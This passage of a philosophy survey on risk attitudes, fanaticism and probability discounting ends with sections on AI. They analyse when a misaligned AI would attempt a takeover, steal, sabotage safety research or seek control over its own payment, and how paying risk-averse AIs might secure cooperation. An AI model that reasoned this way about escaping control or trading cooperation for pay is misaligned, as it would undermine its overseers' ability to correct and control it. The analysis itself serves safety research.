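Wilkinson also argues that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same number should not change which gamble is better. The agent with an s of 1,000 lives violates this principle. It prefers a coin flip for 100 lives to 40 lives for certain, but prefers 4,000 lives for certain to a coin flip for 10,000. Wilkinson says such a switch would make sense for money, since a person's first dollar can matter more than their hundredth, but not for moral value, because each further unit of value is by definition worth as much as the last. But this argument assumes that attitudes to risk should not change with the stakes. Williamson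 and Bottomley think a theory is better if it lets people be more cautious with millions than with loose change.

A third argument concerns an agent that rejects fanaticism but compares policies in the same way whatever happened in the past. Suppose this agent would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Suppose also that its uncertainty about how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilization follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with a width of at least a million lives. As with the background risks that Mu and colleagues studied, adding this uncertainty to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate saving one life for certain, if the long shot could save enough lives. An agent that respects stochastic dominance must then choose the long shot, even though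 it knows that after enough archaeological research it would prefer to save the one life, whatever the research found.

### Russell's reply

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. The Indus Valley argument assumes that if X would not be better than Y whatever we learned, it is not better now. A fanatic violates this principle. In the earlier trade with two St Petersburg tickets, the agent preferred ticket A to ticket B less $100, although it would have preferred B less $100 once it learned what A paid, whatever the amount. An ordinary agent with bounded utility satisfies the principle, and the Indus Valley argument does not apply to it because its choice does depend on what happened there.

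The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background gamble to two options does not change which is better. Russell adapts a construction by Seidenfeld and colleagues to show that separability also fails if only the total number of good lives matters. In their example, X and Y each offered the same chances as a St Petersburg ticket but together always paid $2 more than two such tickets. Suppose the prizes are good lives instead, and every outcome of X and Y has one life fewer. Each is then worse than a St Petersburg game, so by separability the reduced X here and the reduced Y in a distant galaxy are worse than a St Petersburg game in both places. Yet the two options always produce the same total number of lives.

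Separability remains consistent if we apply it only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version still supports fanaticism. But Russell suspects that any reason to accept the restricted version is also a reason to accept the full principle. Wilkinson (2024) replies in *Egyptology and fanaticism* that the premises of the Egyptology argument can still be justified.

Russell also describes a bounded theory that satisfies full separability. It adds separate bounded utilities for nearby and distant lives. An agent who follows it can ignore ancient Egypt but cares where people live. Suppose each utility is the arctangent of the number of lives in millions, and the distant region already has 10 million. Further lives there can add less than 0.1 to total utility, so no number of them could make up for losing the only million lives nearby, which contribute 0.785. Russell does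 not decide between these theories and finds all the consistent ones very strange.

### Infinite prizes and moral uncertainty

Defenders of a limit can point out that fanaticism has strange consequences besides its conflict with Countable Independence. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any given sure lifespan, the same chance of living forever must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia, and will keep looking while they think there is any chance of finding it. An agent with bounded utility can stop looking, provided its limit covers infinite outcomes as well as finite ones.

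It is difficult to keep such a limit while being unsure which moral theory is right. Some philosophers treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and maximize expected utility across theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that if each theory maximizes expected utility, and the agent prefers any option that some theory ranks higher and none ranks lower, the agent's own utility function must be a weighted sum:

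u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The agent gives positive weight to every theory that it thinks has any chance of being right. If one of those theories sets no upper limit on the value of saving lives, and the others also count saving lives as good, the weighted sum has no upper limit either. Such an agent would therefore be a fanatic even if it were 99.9% confident in a bounded theory. To avoid this, it would have to treat moral uncertainty differently, for example by following only the theory it considers most likely.

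## May very small probabilities be ignored?

A limit on utility keeps tiny chances of huge prizes from deciding every choice by reducing how much those prizes are worth. Another approach is to ignore the smallest probabilities without limiting utility. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for the St Petersburg game, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls the idea probability discounting. An agent that does this treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when it ranks its options.

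Kosonen motivates the idea with a story about Satan, who offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings bliss to an enormous number of planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture to everyone on Earth. At most 20 million tosses can take place before the Sun ends life on Earth, and the coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in all of them is one in a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). The prize is large enough to make every toss worth accepting in expectation. One cannot defend accepting the tosses by appealing to the long run, as one can with Samuelson's bets, because refusing every toss will almost certainly turn out better than accepting them all.

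### Where to put the threshold

Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within the next 24 hours. He thought that reasonable people ignore that risk, and so may ignore anything smaller. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row. An agent that ignores every prize less likely than the threshold values the St Petersburg game at about $13 with Buffon's threshold, $17 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's.

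Monton thinks people should ignore very small probabilities, while Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 only that they may. Monton also lets each person choose the threshold below which they ignore a probability. Kosonen notes that this is easier to accept for someone's private choices than for the question of which option is morally better.

Any fixed threshold makes a tiny difference in probability matter enormously. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving a billion lives counts as much as saving about 100,000 lives for certain, but a 1 in 10,001 chance counts for nothing.

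### Two thousand tickets

Suppose an agent draws one of 2,000 tickets at random. The first pays $1,001, the second $1,002, and so on up to $3,000. The agent is certain to win at least $1,001, but each prize has only a 1 in 2,000 chance. If the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000, it ignores every prize and values the draw at nothing.

Pruss (2022) makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. One reply, in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to group neighbouring outcomes before ignoring any. If the groups are $10 wide, each has a 1 in 200 chance, which is too large to ignore. But someone has to choose the width, and groups $1 wide would all be ignored. Kosonen considers lowering the threshold until at least one outcome is not ignored. That works for the tickets, but not for a dart that can land on any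 of infinitely many points, each with probability zero.

Kosonen separates several versions of probability discounting, which treat the tickets differently.

| Version | What the agent does | Value of the 2,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ignores each outcome that is too unlikely, and scales up the other probabilities to add to 1 | nothing |
| Lexical | Does the same, but breaks ties by ordinary expected utility | nothing, so a sure $1 is better |
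| State | Ignores each state of the world that is too unlikely | nothing |
| Stochastic | Lowers the top prizes to the highest level that it is likely enough to reach, and treats losses similarly | $2,000.50 |
| Tail | Cuts an equal slice of probability from the best and the worst outcomes | $2,000.50 |

The last two avoid the problem because they use the chance of getting at least a given amount, not exactly that amount. Tail discounting drops the two best and the two worst tickets. Pruss asks which outcomes should go first if we ignore unlikely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold, and tail discounting also answers that question.

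### Dominated choices and cycles

Naive discounting makes an agent indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a negligible chance of $1 million. The lexical version takes the free ticket, because it breaks the tie by expected utility. But it still makes the agent choose some dominated options. In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 3% and utility is linear in dollars:

| Option | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
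|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is better in the second column. But the total chance of $100 is 1% for A and 2% for B, so the agent ignores that prize. A is then worth 0.5/0.99 × 10 = $5.05 and B is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10 = $5.00. Raising the prize in the second column moved that column's probability from $10, which the agent counts, to $100, which the agent ignores.

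An agent that ignores unlikely states instead of outcomes avoids this mistake, since it drops the same two middle columns for both options and then breaks the tie in favour of B. But it can have circular preferences. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a machine draws a number from 1 to 100:

- A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 whatever the number.
- C pays $1,000 on number 1, and otherwise $1.

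The agent needs only two states to compare A with B, "1 or 2" and "3 to 100". The first has a probability of 2%, so it counts, and A is worth $20 against B's $10. Comparing B with C requires separating number 1 from the rest. The agent ignores number 1, so B is worth $10 and C is worth $1. Comparing C with A requires separating 1, 2 and the rest. The agent ignores 1 and 2, so C is worth $1 and A is worth nothing. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

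The agent can break the circle by using a single division of the states for all the options on offer. It then picks B from the three, but picks A when only A and B are available. Comparing each option separately with doing nothing removes this dependence on the menu, but brings back the dominated choice in the table.

### Cutting off the extremes

The stochastic and tail versions rank B above A in that table because they give the two options equal discounted values and B has the higher ordinary expected utility.

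An agent that uses either version still has to decide whether to apply it to final outcomes or to changes. Suppose the threshold is 2%, and the agent must choose between a sure gain of $1 and an option with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. If an agent with stochastic discounting looks only at changes, it ignores the possible loss and takes the risky option. If it looks at final wealth and already has $2,000, it takes the sure dollar. It is certain to have at least $1,000 whichever option it picks, so it doesn't ignore the outcome in which it has only that much. Looking at final outcomes can also make an agent count very unlikely rewards that it would otherwise ignore. An agent that already thinks it has a reasonable chance of going to heaven would not ignore a mugger's promise of an equally good reward.

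Both versions also violate Independence, and Kosonen gives an alarming example. An agent would rather get nothing than take a coin flip between gaining $1 and losing $1 million. In a second situation, the agent has a 98% chance of getting $1 whatever it chooses, and faces the original choice only in the remaining 2% of cases.

| In the remaining cases | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 |
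| Takes the coin flip | −$1 million | $1 | $1 |

With stochastic discounting and a threshold of 2%, the agent ignores the loss. The second row is worth 99 cents and the first 98, so the agent now prefers the coin flip. It would do so even if the loss were a trillion dollars. Tail discounting leads to the same reversal with a threshold of 1%.

A trader can exploit this. Suppose the agent holds the gamble in the second row, but can swap the coin flip for a payoff of zero if the remaining 2% case occurs. It would then swap, because the chance of losing $1 million would be 50%. Since the agent foresees this, it treats its position as the first row, worth 98 cents. It will therefore pay half a cent to lock in the second row, which it could have kept for free by never swapping.

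A resolute agent could plan not to swap and stick to the plan. But then it would have to face an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1, when it could walk away. Kosonen considers this unreasonable even for a resolute agent. It is also much harder to defend than the resolute choices that Buchak's theory requires, where the agent would have to keep a sure million when it would rather gamble, which is not a bad outcome.

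### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities can lead an agent to accept an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward. With the 2,000 tickets, someone could offer the agent one cent to accept death if ticket 1 wins, another cent to accept death if ticket 2 wins, and so on. An agent who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 would ignore each risk and accept every offer. By the end, the agent would have $20 and be certain to die.

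Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton both reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The 2,000 offers together bring certain death, so the agent should refuse them. This deals with Isaacs's case if the agent knows the offers are coming, but it makes the theory's verdicts depend on which choices count as similar and how many of them the agent expects, much as Thoma found for Buchak's theory. The reply does not help with Kosonen's money pump, which has no series of similar choices to group.

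Risks can add up across people too. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air over a crowd. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit by the falling bullet, but someone will probably be hit. If we ignore negligible risks, firing is better for every individual, yet it is clearly worse overall. An agent that ignores small probabilities must therefore reject the principle that an option is better if it is better for each person.

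The same question arises for efforts to prevent human extinction. A forum post, *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, reports Kosonen's view that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. A $1,000 donation's proportional share of that reduction is 1 in 100 billion. Buffon's threshold would exclude both probabilities, Condorcet's only the second, and Monton's neither. Kosonen argues that donors should consider what they can achieve together. The answer then depends less on the size of each donation, but it still depends on the threshold.

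### Forbidding only dominated options

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. This keeps only the part of expected utility theory that almost nobody disputes, rather than adding a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

The rule ranks some options that expected value cannot, such as Altadena above Pasadena. But it seems far too permissive. It allows a person to save ten lives with probability 0.51 instead of 1,000 lives with probability 0.5, because the first option gives a slightly higher chance of saving at least one life. Tarsney answers that if the total value of the world is what matters, each option adds to a sum that is already very uncertain. That uncertainty can make one option dominate another that it would not dominate in isolation, as background risk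 did for Rabin's small bet.

Take an option that saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and causes one death if it lands tails. The alternative is to do nothing. Neither option dominates the other by itself. Now let B be the value of everything else in the world, measured in lives, and suppose that it is independent of the coin. For any level x, the gamble can change whether the world reaches x in only two ways:

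- It lifts the world to x if the coin lands heads and B is below x by no more than two lives.
- It drops the world below x if the coin lands tails and B is at least x but less than x + 1.

The gamble dominates doing nothing if the first is likelier than the second at every level. Tarsney illustrates this with a Cauchy distribution for B that has its centre at 0 and a scale of 10, so that B has a 50% chance of being between −10 and 10. Its density at x is 1/(10π(1 + (x/10)²)), which gives these results:

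| Level x | Chance of lifting the world to x | Chance of dropping it below x |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.031% | 0.016% |
| −10 | 1.44% | 0.84% |
| 0 | 3.14% | 1.59% |
| 10 | 1.76% | 0.76% |
| 100 | 0.032% | 0.016% |

The gamble comes closest to failing around −10, where the density rises fastest in proportion to its height. Even there, the first chance is about 1.7 times the second, so the gamble is better at every level and Tarsney's rule requires the agent to take it.

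This result would not hold if B were normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 10, for example, the gamble would lower the chance of reaching any level below about −48, because the normal density falls off faster and faster. Dominance of this kind requires tails that shrink no faster than exponentially.

### The general results

Tarsney proves a sufficient condition for dominance. Compare the two options' chances of reaching each level, leaving out the background. Add up the first option's advantages over all levels, then add up its disadvantages. The first option dominates if

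advantages / disadvantages > the largest ratio between two densities of B within the range of the payoffs.

In the example, the advantages come to ½ × 2 = 1 and the disadvantages to ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the left side is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The payoffs span three lives, and over that range the Cauchy density changes by a factor of at most about 1.35. As we stretch the background, this factor approaches 1, so any option with a higher expected value will eventually dominate.

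Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved, without assuming a particular kind of background, that if a gamble X has a higher mean than a gamble Y, some random quantity Z, independent of both, makes X + Z stochastically dominate Y + Z. If the means are equal but X has the lower variance, some independent Z makes X + Z better than Y + Z for every risk-averse expected utility maximizer who prefers more to less. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends the theorem to pairs of gambles that have more moments in common, such as mean and variance, and differ in the next.

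Under this theorem, each pair of gambles has a suitable Z, but no single Z need work for all pairs. Tarsney's argument therefore depends on how uncertain people are about the rest of the world. To show that quite modest uncertainty can have a large effect, he assumes that the agent is 95% confident that B is within 500 lives of its centre. In the next table, each gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving the stated number of lives. The Laplace distribution is symmetrical, with exponential tails.

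| Lives saved | Expected value favours the gamble if p is above | It dominates doing nothing, with a Laplace background | With a Cauchy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |

For the ordinary gamble, the rule is almost as strict as expected value. For the longer shot, p has to be 12 times as high as expected value requires if the background is Laplace, and 38 times as high if it is Cauchy. Tarsney also proves that if the chance of a prize is small enough, no increase in the size of the prize can make the gamble dominant.

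This differs from ignoring small probabilities because the limit applies to the combined chance of all the large prizes, so dividing one prize into 2,000 slightly different ones makes no difference. The limit also varies with the background and with what the agent would give up. An agent that follows Tarsney's rule may accept a long shot below the limit, but does not have to. Tarsney points out that this agent can keep its wallet when facing a mugger as long as its confidence in the mugger's promises eventually falls below the limit, even if that confidence never falls as fast as the promises grow.

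### How small is too small?

Tarsney estimates the limit for a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a chance p of saving an astronomical number. The long shot dominates only if, at every level x,

p × P(B is below x) > P(B is below x by no more than one life),

where P stands for probability and the prize is much larger than the spread of B. The right side is smaller when the background is more spread out. Tarsney finds that the limit is roughly 1 divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of the distribution. He takes a billion lives as a conservative figure for that width, so the limit is about one in a billion or lower.

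The estimate depends heavily on that figure and on the shape of the distribution. The next table applies the inequality to several backgrounds.

| Background | The long shot dominates if p is above about |
|---|---|
| Laplace or Cauchy, middle half 1,000 lives wide | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Laplace or Cauchy, middle half 1 billion lives wide | 1.4 in 1 billion |
| Laplace or Cauchy, middle half 10^30 lives wide | 1.4 in 10^30 |
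| Normal, any width | no chance short of certainty |
| 99% normal with a standard deviation of 1 billion, 1% Laplace with a scale of 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion |
| 99% Laplace with a scale of 1 billion, 1% Laplace with a scale of 1,000, both with the same centre | 1 in 100,000 |

The fifth row supports one of Tarsney's arguments. If someone is nearly sure that the background is normal but gives a little credence to heavier tails, their overall distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so the requirement on shape is easy to meet.

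The last row is less favourable because a 1% credence that the total is almost fixed raises the limit ten-thousandfold. That credence concentrates probability in a narrow range where one sure life makes a noticeable difference. So the agent must give very little credence to any view on which the total isn't very uncertain, rather than merely think such views improbable.

The third row raises the opposite worry, because a billion lives is a low estimate for someone who counts all the value in the universe. The observable part alone contains at least 200 billion galaxies, and Tarsney knows of no upper limit on the size of the whole. On one prior he takes from cosmologists, the probability of a finite universe of volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3), so the chance of exceeding a given volume falls only a hundredfold when the volume grows a thousandfold.

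Tarsney suggests that a person may plausibly refuse a 1 in 10^30 chance of enabling 10^52 future lives. But if the middle half of the background distribution spans much more than 10^30 lives, while still being small compared with the prize, the long shot dominates and refusing it is irrational. The rule would then let the agent refuse few of the long shots that people find absurd. Tarsney replies that this would be a discovery rather than an objection, because the case against choosing dominated options is stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities.

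That reply is reasonable if the background is independent of the choice, but the two may not be independent. For example, people may be uncertain about the total because they do not know which minds can suffer or how much. That uncertainty also affects how much good the long shot would do, so the theorems no longer apply directly. The universe may also be infinite, and Tarsney leaves open how to extend the argument to that case.

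Probability discounting can conflict with stochastic dominance. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 lives, and an agent can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a billion. With the background included, the gamble stochastically dominates the certain option. An agent that considers only the changes it makes and ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 will save the one life, and so choose the dominated option. Kosonen accepts that versions of discounting that leave out the background must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

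### Is dominance enough?

As in Wilkinson's Indus Valley case, the background can make an option obligatory even though the agent would no longer be obliged to take it after learning about the background. This is less troubling than the trade with two St Petersburg tickets, because the news only permits Tarsney's agent to choose something else and does not reverse its preference.

The rule also permits a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. Suppose an agent can save a life for certain or take an extreme long shot, and neither option dominates the other. The agent may swap the sure life for the long shot, and then swap the long shot for saving the same life at a cost of $100. Both swaps are permissible, but the agent ends up with an option dominated by the one it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up, although the rule does not require it to.

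In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) calls it absurd to say that one option is better than another only if it dominates, and recommends dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The objection is strongest when an agent's concerns are narrow. Someone who cares only about the ten or 1,000 lives at stake, not the total, has no background to appeal to, and Tarsney's rule lets them choose the worse-looking gamble. An expected utility maximizer with a sufficiently curved utility function could make the same choice, but would then have to apply the same function to its other choices.

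## How does an AI agent's attitude to risk affect its reasons to seize power?

Suppose an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It could make far more if it escaped human control and took over the world's resources. But the attempt might fail, and its developers would then shut it down or retrain it. Whether the attempt is worthwhile for the AI depends on its chance of success, what it can expect if it does not try, and how it ranks gambles.

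### When power is worth a risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an AI that maximizes expected utility if we do not know its goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles it can bring about. A wider range never lowers the agent's expected utility, because it can still choose any gamble from the narrower one. If the range widens in every direction, as it might with more money or computing power, then any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk to gain the wider range.

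But we often cannot say which of two positions gives an agent more useful power without knowing what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with a probability of 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
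|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes have utility 1, one has 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome has utility 1, three have 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This difficulty mostly disappears for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that such power will tempt most expected utility maximizers unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He leaves open how likely an AI would be to seek power if it had only a limited chance of succeeding and would lose a great deal if it failed.

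Suppose an AI maximizes expected utility and assigns utility 1 to a successful takeover and 0 to a failed one. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is higher than the utility of not trying. If not trying has utility 0, any chance of success is enough. If not trying has utility 0.98, the chance must be above 98%.

### The price of cooperation

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill propose making the alternative to seizing power more attractive to AIs. Developers would pay AIs for their work and, subject to some vetting, let them spend the money as they liked. Developers would also train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that small payments would be enough.

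In the paper's main example, an AI can either rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining resources worth W dollars and otherwise nothing, or cooperate in return for a promised payment of x dollars. The AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep the promise, and it gets nothing if they don't. A risk-neutral AI cooperates only if 0.51x is more than 0.5W, so x must be more than about 98% of W. An AI that follows Buchak's theory, with linear utility and r(p) = p², cooperates only if 0.51²x is more than 0.5²W, which lowers the required payment only to about 96% of W.

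Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), utility never rises above 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5, however large W is. The AI therefore cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−αx)) > 0.5

which means that x must be more than ln(51)/α. With α = 0.01 this is $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. The table compares several rules. Its dollar figures for CARA are rounded up, and the logarithm is applied to 1 + x because log 0 is not finite.

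| How the AI values resources | Payment that wins cooperation |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | about 98% of W |
| Linear utility with r(p) = p² | about 96% of W |
| Logarithm, with W = 10^30 | about 26% of W |
| CARA, α = 10^(−30), with W = 10^30 | about 97% of W |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | $3.94 million |
| arctan(x/s), with s = $1,000 | about $32,500 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $394 |

Risk aversion alone therefore does little to lower the price of an agent's cooperation. Buchak's agent turns down many favourable small bets, but it would still demand almost everything. The logarithmic agent's price keeps rising with W. An upper limit on utility is not enough either. The CARA agent with α = 10^(−30) has one, but its utility is still far from the limit when it owns W, so it behaves almost like a risk-neutral agent. Cooperation is cheap when the agent's utility levels off at a sum that humans can afford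 to pay.

Ignoring very small probabilities changes nothing here, because all the probabilities are close to one half. It would stop a risk-neutral AI only from attempting a takeover with a negligible chance of success. Stochastic dominance alone can't rank the two options for any payment x below W, because cooperating is more likely to yield at least x, but rebelling is more likely to yield more than x.

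The $394 is a present value, equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts later payments at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens to thousands of times more, in case humans have misjudged how cautious the AI is or how much it trusts them. The less cautious AI with α = 0.000001 would need about $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for the work of a very capable system.

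Developers could also pay a misaligned AI to do work that it would otherwise do badly on purpose. Suppose completing a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. If the AI could spend its payment on anything harmless, its spending could also show developers what its goals are.

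Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other utility functions with an upper limit because a CARA agent does not become bolder as it gets richer. The function −1/x, where x is the AI's total wealth, also has an upper limit, but in the same example an AI with this function would want 50 times the wealth it already had in order to cooperate, if a failed rebellion left that wealth untouched. Each payment would therefore increase the amount needed for the next. With $1,000 the AI would cooperate for a little over $50,000, but with $1 million it would want a little over $50 million.

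### When money is not enough

For a CARA agent, the lowest payment depends on two probabilities:

x = (1/α) × ln[P(payment) / (P(payment) − P(successful rebellion))]

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 50% | 50% | no payment is enough |

An AI that is almost sure of winning will therefore rebel unless it is even surer of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit but reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, perhaps as earlier stages of the same system's training. These AIs would have reason to doubt that a takeover would succeed, since an apparent opportunity might be a test. Humans could pay them to reveal their goals and help align their successors. Humans would get this help only for a limited period, so the proposal's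 value depends on how long that period lasts and how well humans use it.

An AI also has reason to doubt that it will be paid, because developers control most of what it sees and people often make AIs false offers. A company can reduce this doubt by building up a record of making small payments, which it could not do with payments as large as half the universe. The same caution protects against rival bidders. An AI that thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving $394 from its developer will not work for an outsider whose promise it trusts only 50%, even if the outsider offers everything.

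Too much caution creates a different danger, because the AI may prefer a small, near-certain gain from stealing to a larger, less certain gain from cooperating. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI cooperates. With α = 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating only 0.51, so it steals. It switches to stealing at an α of about 0.072.

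Thornley and MacAskill use this example to show why developers should not aim for extreme caution, but the problem affects their example AI too. With α = 0.01 and the same probabilities, it would steal any sum above about $70. Offering it more than $394 would hardly help, because the expected utility of cooperating can never exceed 0.51 for an AI that thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid. To prevent theft as well as rebellion, developers have to make payment more likely than success at any tempting kind of misbehaviour, and a 51% chance is far too low for that.

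### Catastrophes and useful risks

Because a CARA utility function has no lower limit, these AIs give enormous weight to disasters. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. When p is −2,000, its utility is about −485 million. The AI would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

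Such an AI may cooperate even when a successful takeover would make the world safe. Suppose there is an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion prevents it completely, while a payment lets the AI make 394 blue paperclips even if the catastrophe happens. If the AI rebels, it faces a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. If it cooperates, it faces a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a milder one, in which it still makes the blue paperclips. The blue paperclips make the catastrophe about 51 times less bad for this AI, so the 10.2% chance counts as much as a 0.2% chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to just under a 10% chance of the full catastrophe, so the AI prefers it to rebelling.

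The reply depends on the payment arriving and being useful during a catastrophe. The same condition determines whether a cautious AI will take risks that humans consider worthwhile. An AI that cared about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. If the AI expects to receive its payment in a share q of catastrophes, it will tolerate instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − q). This factor is 2 if q is 50% and 10 if q is 90%, but a factor of 1,000 would require q to be 99.9%.

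Thornley and MacAskill do not claim to have solved this problem, and they advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare. They think it fits better with AIs that aim to follow instructions within set limits, for which the worst outcome is a serious act of disobedience. An AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with other people's. Similarly, hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own money will take larger risks with the fund's.

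A related worry is that a takeover might appeal to a cautious AI because it makes the future more predictable. An AI that cooperates can't be sure how many paperclips there will be in total, because even a small purchase of paperclips can change who meets whom, which people are born and what they later produce. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this uncertainty hardly changes the payment needed for the AI to cooperate. If a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips and remove all such uncertainty, the payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18.

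Their calculation assumes that expected utility remains finite under the uncertainty. This assumption can fail for the same reason that background risk can make a small bet or a long shot dominate the safe option. If every outcome in the original example also includes an independent quantity that follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 200 paperclips, very low totals become likely enough to make the expected utility of both options infinitely negative, so CARA cannot rank them. For a large enough W, rebelling also stochastically dominates cooperating for 394 paperclips, so an AI that respects dominance must rebel.

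Expected utility stays finite if the AI cares only about its own wealth and that wealth cannot fall below zero. The proposal is therefore easier to defend for an AI that cares about its bank balance than for one that cares about the total amount of something in the world. A lower limit on utility would also keep expected utility finite, but the AI's choices would then depend on its wealth.

### Would the caution last?

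Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI's preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but they see nothing that would push the AI to abandon it on reflection. CARA agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the usual money pumps do not work on them. Arguments from the long run also do not persuade them, as with Samuelson's bets.

This shows that the AI could keep its preferences without contradiction, but it might still abandon them. People who find timidity absurd in the devil's trades object to the choices themselves rather than to any inconsistency, and an AI that learned to reason from human writing might come to share that objection.

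A limit on utility also leaves an AI with one reason to seek power. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, may never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it could go on using resources to become more certain. Similarly, suppose an AI has been promised $394 and thinks it has a 51% chance of getting it. Increasing the sum can add at most 0.01 to its expected utility, while raising the chance of payment to 99% would add 0.47. The AI therefore has a strong reason to seek control over whether it is paid, and little reason to seek more money.

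Reliable payment removes most of this incentive. An AI that is certain of receiving $800 already has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Bostrom's point applies most strongly to AIs that distrust their developers or are powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning.

### Training an AI to be cautious

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is a practical training target because a developer can calculate the correct choice between two stated gambles without knowing how much the AI owns or expects to earn. It is much harder to tell whether an AI given an instruction such as "write good software" has done what the developer wanted. CARA is also a broad target, since a misaligned AI can meet it while keeping almost any goal, as long as it values resources cautiously.

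Thornley and MacAskill suggest offering AIs real gambles during training and letting them spend what they win. They also derive a way to add payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the AI gets a numerical reward for each attempt at a task. Each point of reward should raise the AI's utility by the same amount β. Leaving out discounting, an AI with wealth A that earns reward r should receive

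payment = (1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − βr × e^(αA))]

With α = 0.01, β = 0.1 and no initial wealth, the first reward point pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. Under this payment scheme, an AI that learns to maximize expected reward also learns to maximize expected CARA utility. A tenth point would bring utility to its limit, which no finite payment can do, so developers would have to cap the total reward or choose a smaller β.

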